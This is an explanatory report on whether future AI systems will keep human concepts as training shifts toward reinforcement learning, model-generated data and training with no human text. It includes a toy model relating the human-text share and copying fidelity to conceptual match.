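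Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human data "may also make future AI systems harder to interpret". Yet learning from experience can teach human concepts. A dog learns only from experience, as they point out, and much of that experience involves people. An assistant whose reward depends on whether its user enjoyed a cake has a reason to learn what people find tasty. Silver and Sutton propose that users guide an agent's rewards in this way, which would preserve some of the pull toward human concepts without any human text. An agent that only searches for stronger materials would have much less reason to learn such concepts.

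### Rewards before language

In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025), Han, Pari and colleagues propose reversing the usual order of training. They suspect that predicting human text leads a model to rely on superficial patterns, and that later RL can't fully undo this. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating human games, and AlphaZero surpassed it without using any.

They trained players on a small 9×9 Go board to isolate the effect of that human start. One player learned entirely by RL, and another first imitated games by 100 top human players. The RL-only player won every game against the imitator. After the imitator had also trained with RL, the RL-only player won more often when a larger penalty had held the imitator near its starting point. It won 66% of games with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and 92% with a coefficient of 0.5.

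The experiment mainly shows that the penalty limits what RL can find, though Han and colleagues take it as evidence that human data does. They expect that without the penalty and with unlimited training, both players would reach the same strategy. If so, enough RL would erase the influence of the human games, at least in a game with one clear goal.

They argue that developers can't simply remove the penalty from language models, because the models would start writing gibberish that still earned rewards. The danger may be smaller when a program checks the answer. R1-Zero's penalty was very weak, and the model still solved problems in recognisable English and Chinese.

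A language model with random parameters would almost never earn a reward for its text, so Han and colleagues propose starting with logic games that use few symbols and gradually get harder. They would then keep the network's middle layers, which they expect to hold its reasoning skills, and adapt the outer layers to language. A separate memory would store facts.

In such a model, the categories used for reasoning would form before it read any human text. But if later training can undo earlier training, learning language at the end could replace unfamiliar categories with human ones. Han and colleagues didn't build this system, and they accept that skills from artificial games might not transfer to language at all. They also consider the objection that reasoning and knowledge may be inseparable. For example, choosing a porcelain cup over a metal one for very hot coffee could be an inference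 or a memory of what people do.

### Whether more RL means less convergence

*Varieties of doom*, a forum post about AI risk, points to growing support for the idea that models above a certain scale learn similar features. Some commenters reply that this may be true of today's language models but is less likely to be true of future ones, because of RL. A model in RL trains on its own attempts, so early successes influence what it tries next. It can settle on a local maximum, a solution better than any small variation on it but worse than some quite different solution. If separate training runs settle on different local maxima, they won't converge on the same concepts.

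The forum argument is reasonable for systems that start from random parameters. But for a model that starts from human text, it also gives a reason to expect human concepts to last, because a learner that easily gets stuck will tend to stay near its starting point, which is full of human categories. The argument therefore supports the worry about systems trained without human text much more than the worry about longer RL runs on ordinary language models.

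The main reply to the forum argument is that RL mostly reuses what pretraining supplied. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) points out that RL post-training starts with strong prior knowledge and doesn't have to discover good behaviour from scratch. Marks and colleagues describe pretraining as teaching a model to imitate many characters, and post-training as bringing out and refining one of them, the assistant.

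Both descriptions fit Elcock and colleagues' results, but neither guarantees that the pattern will continue with much more RL. Marks and colleagues list the effect of scaling up RL as an open question, and they also ask how anyone would notice if a model stopped behaving like one of its characters. *Foom & Doom 2*, another forum post, argues that RL is more dangerous than pretraining and that future AI systems will differ in important ways from current language models. If so, even good measurements of today's models would be weak evidence about those future systems.

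### Whether more capable models diverge anyway

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes three pressures toward unfamiliar concepts. There may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and people's way reflects their own needs and brains. Other concepts may be more useful than human ones for a given task. The true structure of the world may also be very different from how people imagine it.

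Human text mainly counteracts the first pressure, by showing a model which of the many workable systems of concepts people use. It does less to counteract the other two, which grow as a model becomes more capable. On this view, a sufficiently advanced model might develop better concepts than ours even if it trained only on human text, and keeping the share of human text high would only delay the change.

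According to the essay, not every concept is likely to change. Physicists have replaced the ancient Greeks' ideas about matter, but people still recognise dogs much as the Greeks did. A more capable model may find no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people already use. The essay predicts the most change in theoretical concepts, such as those of physics and mathematics, and in specialised ones invented for a particular purpose, such as a pawn in chess.

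Binz and colleagues found that newer pretrained models are still getting better at predicting human behavior, which is somewhat reassuring. But a model could use one set of concepts to predict people and another to solve physics problems. If so, the tests researchers use most, which cover everyday objects, would miss the areas where concepts change first.

### A toy model of share and fidelity

A simple calculation helps separate the amount of human text from the quality of what replaces it. It is an illustration made for this report, not a published result.

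Suppose each generation of models trains on a share $h$ of fresh human text and a share $1-h$ of text from the previous generation. Let $m_t$ be the match between generation $t$'s concepts and people's, where 1 is a perfect match. Human text passes on the full human structure. Model-made text passes on a fraction $r$ of whatever structure its generator had. Then

$$m_{t+1} = h + (1-h)\,r\,m_t$$

After enough generations the match stops changing. Setting $m_{t+1} = m_t = m$ gives

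$$m = \frac{h}{1-(1-h)r}$$

| Human share $h$ | Fidelity $r$ | Settled match $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

If each copy loses 10% of the structure, cutting the human share from 30% to 5% lowers the match from 0.81 to 0.34. But if each copy loses only 1%, a model with 5% human text has a match slightly above 0.81. A very small human share can therefore keep the match high if each copy loses little enough.

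The reason is easier to see if we write the same result as

$$m = \frac{h}{h + (1-h)(1-r)}$$

In each generation, fresh human text adds structure in proportion to its share $h$, and imperfect copying removes it in proportion to $(1-h)(1-r)$, where $r$ is the fraction of structure a copy keeps. The match falls to one half when $h = (1-h)(1-r)$. That happens at a human share of about 9% when copies lose a tenth of the structure, and at about 1% when they lose a hundredth.

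The decline also takes time. With $h = 0.05$ and $r = 0.9$, a match that starts at 1 is still 0.64 after five generations and 0.48 after ten. With no human text, any loss in copying, however small, eventually reduces the match to zero.

The model leaves out a great deal:

- It treats conceptual structure as a single quantity, although rare categories probably fade much faster than common ones.
- It assumes that fresh human text contributes to the match in proportion to its share. But 5% of a 30-trillion-token corpus is still 1.5 trillion tokens, and a model may need far fewer to learn what people call a tree.
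- It discards old human text, whereas developers usually keep it.
- It has no RL, so nothing in it rewards a new category.
- It assumes that only human text can restore lost structure.

The last assumption matters a great deal if models can learn some human concepts from the world without human text. Suppose any capable learner would discover 60% of them, and the other 40% depend on human text. The pessimistic case of 0.34 would then become $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.34$, or 0.74. The average would not show that almost all of the loss falls on concepts such as "vegetable" and "deception".

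Nobody seems to have measured $r$. A researcher could estimate it by training one model on human text and another only on the first model's output, then comparing each model's similarity map with the human one. The estimate would depend on how the first model produced its output. A faithful rewrite of a human page should have a much higher $r$ than unprompted text from the same model.

### Three ways the pull could weaken

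Human influence could weaken through more RL on a model first trained on human text, through repeated training on model output, or through training with no human text. Each would need different conditions and leave different evidence.

| Route | Conditions | Sign that the pull is weakening | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More RL on a human-text base | long runs, a weak penalty for drift, rewards that favour unfamiliar categories | one model's match with people keeps falling as its RL continues | Studdiford and colleagues and Elcock and colleagues, on small models |
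| Repeated reuse of model output | little fresh human text, poor copying, old text discarded | similarity maps move away from the human one over several generations | apparently nobody |
| No human text | a way to learn many subjects from random parameters | probes for human concepts fail on a capable system, and people can't learn the concepts it uses | Schut and colleagues, in chess only |

Developers are already shifting training toward RL, though the conditions for a large change may not yet hold. To check for one, a developer could save versions of one model throughout a long RL run and test each with the same similarity questions and the same probe for deception. Training a second copy on more human text with the same amount of compute would show whether RL caused any change. No frontier developer appears to have published such a series of tests. The closest thing to a warning is the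 growing gap in Binz and colleagues' Qwen results, but that gap is in behaviour and reflects several kinds of post-training.

The only date for this route comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. In its September 2027 chapter, which a commenter on Marks and colleagues' essay cites, RL compute overtakes pretraining compute and begins to change the AI system's character significantly. Cursor has already used more compute for post-training than for pretraining, but no one has reported how its model's concepts changed.

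Repeated reuse of model output is less likely to cause problems while developers keep their old human text. A developer who discarded it might not notice the effect at first, because common categories and average test scores could change little for several generations of models. Researchers studying model collapse already train long chains of models, so they could add the similarity questions with little extra work. The most useful questions would cover rare categories and those that depend on human purposes.

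Training without human text could cause the largest change, but it faces the greatest technical obstacles. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, is attempting this. Sequoia Capital, an investor, describes the method as "no pre-training, no human data" in its announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, and hopes for agents that develop non-human strategies for reasoning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and later hired three researchers who had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a system that mastered the video game StarCraft II.

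Sutton has cofounded a separate company, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that the two call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. If they are right, an agent confined to artificial games would struggle in the real world, while one that learned among people would keep encountering human categories.

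Neither company appears to have published a general system whose concepts researchers could examine. In April 2025 Silver and Sutton called the transition to learning from experience "imminent", but they did not say in what year it would produce such a system.
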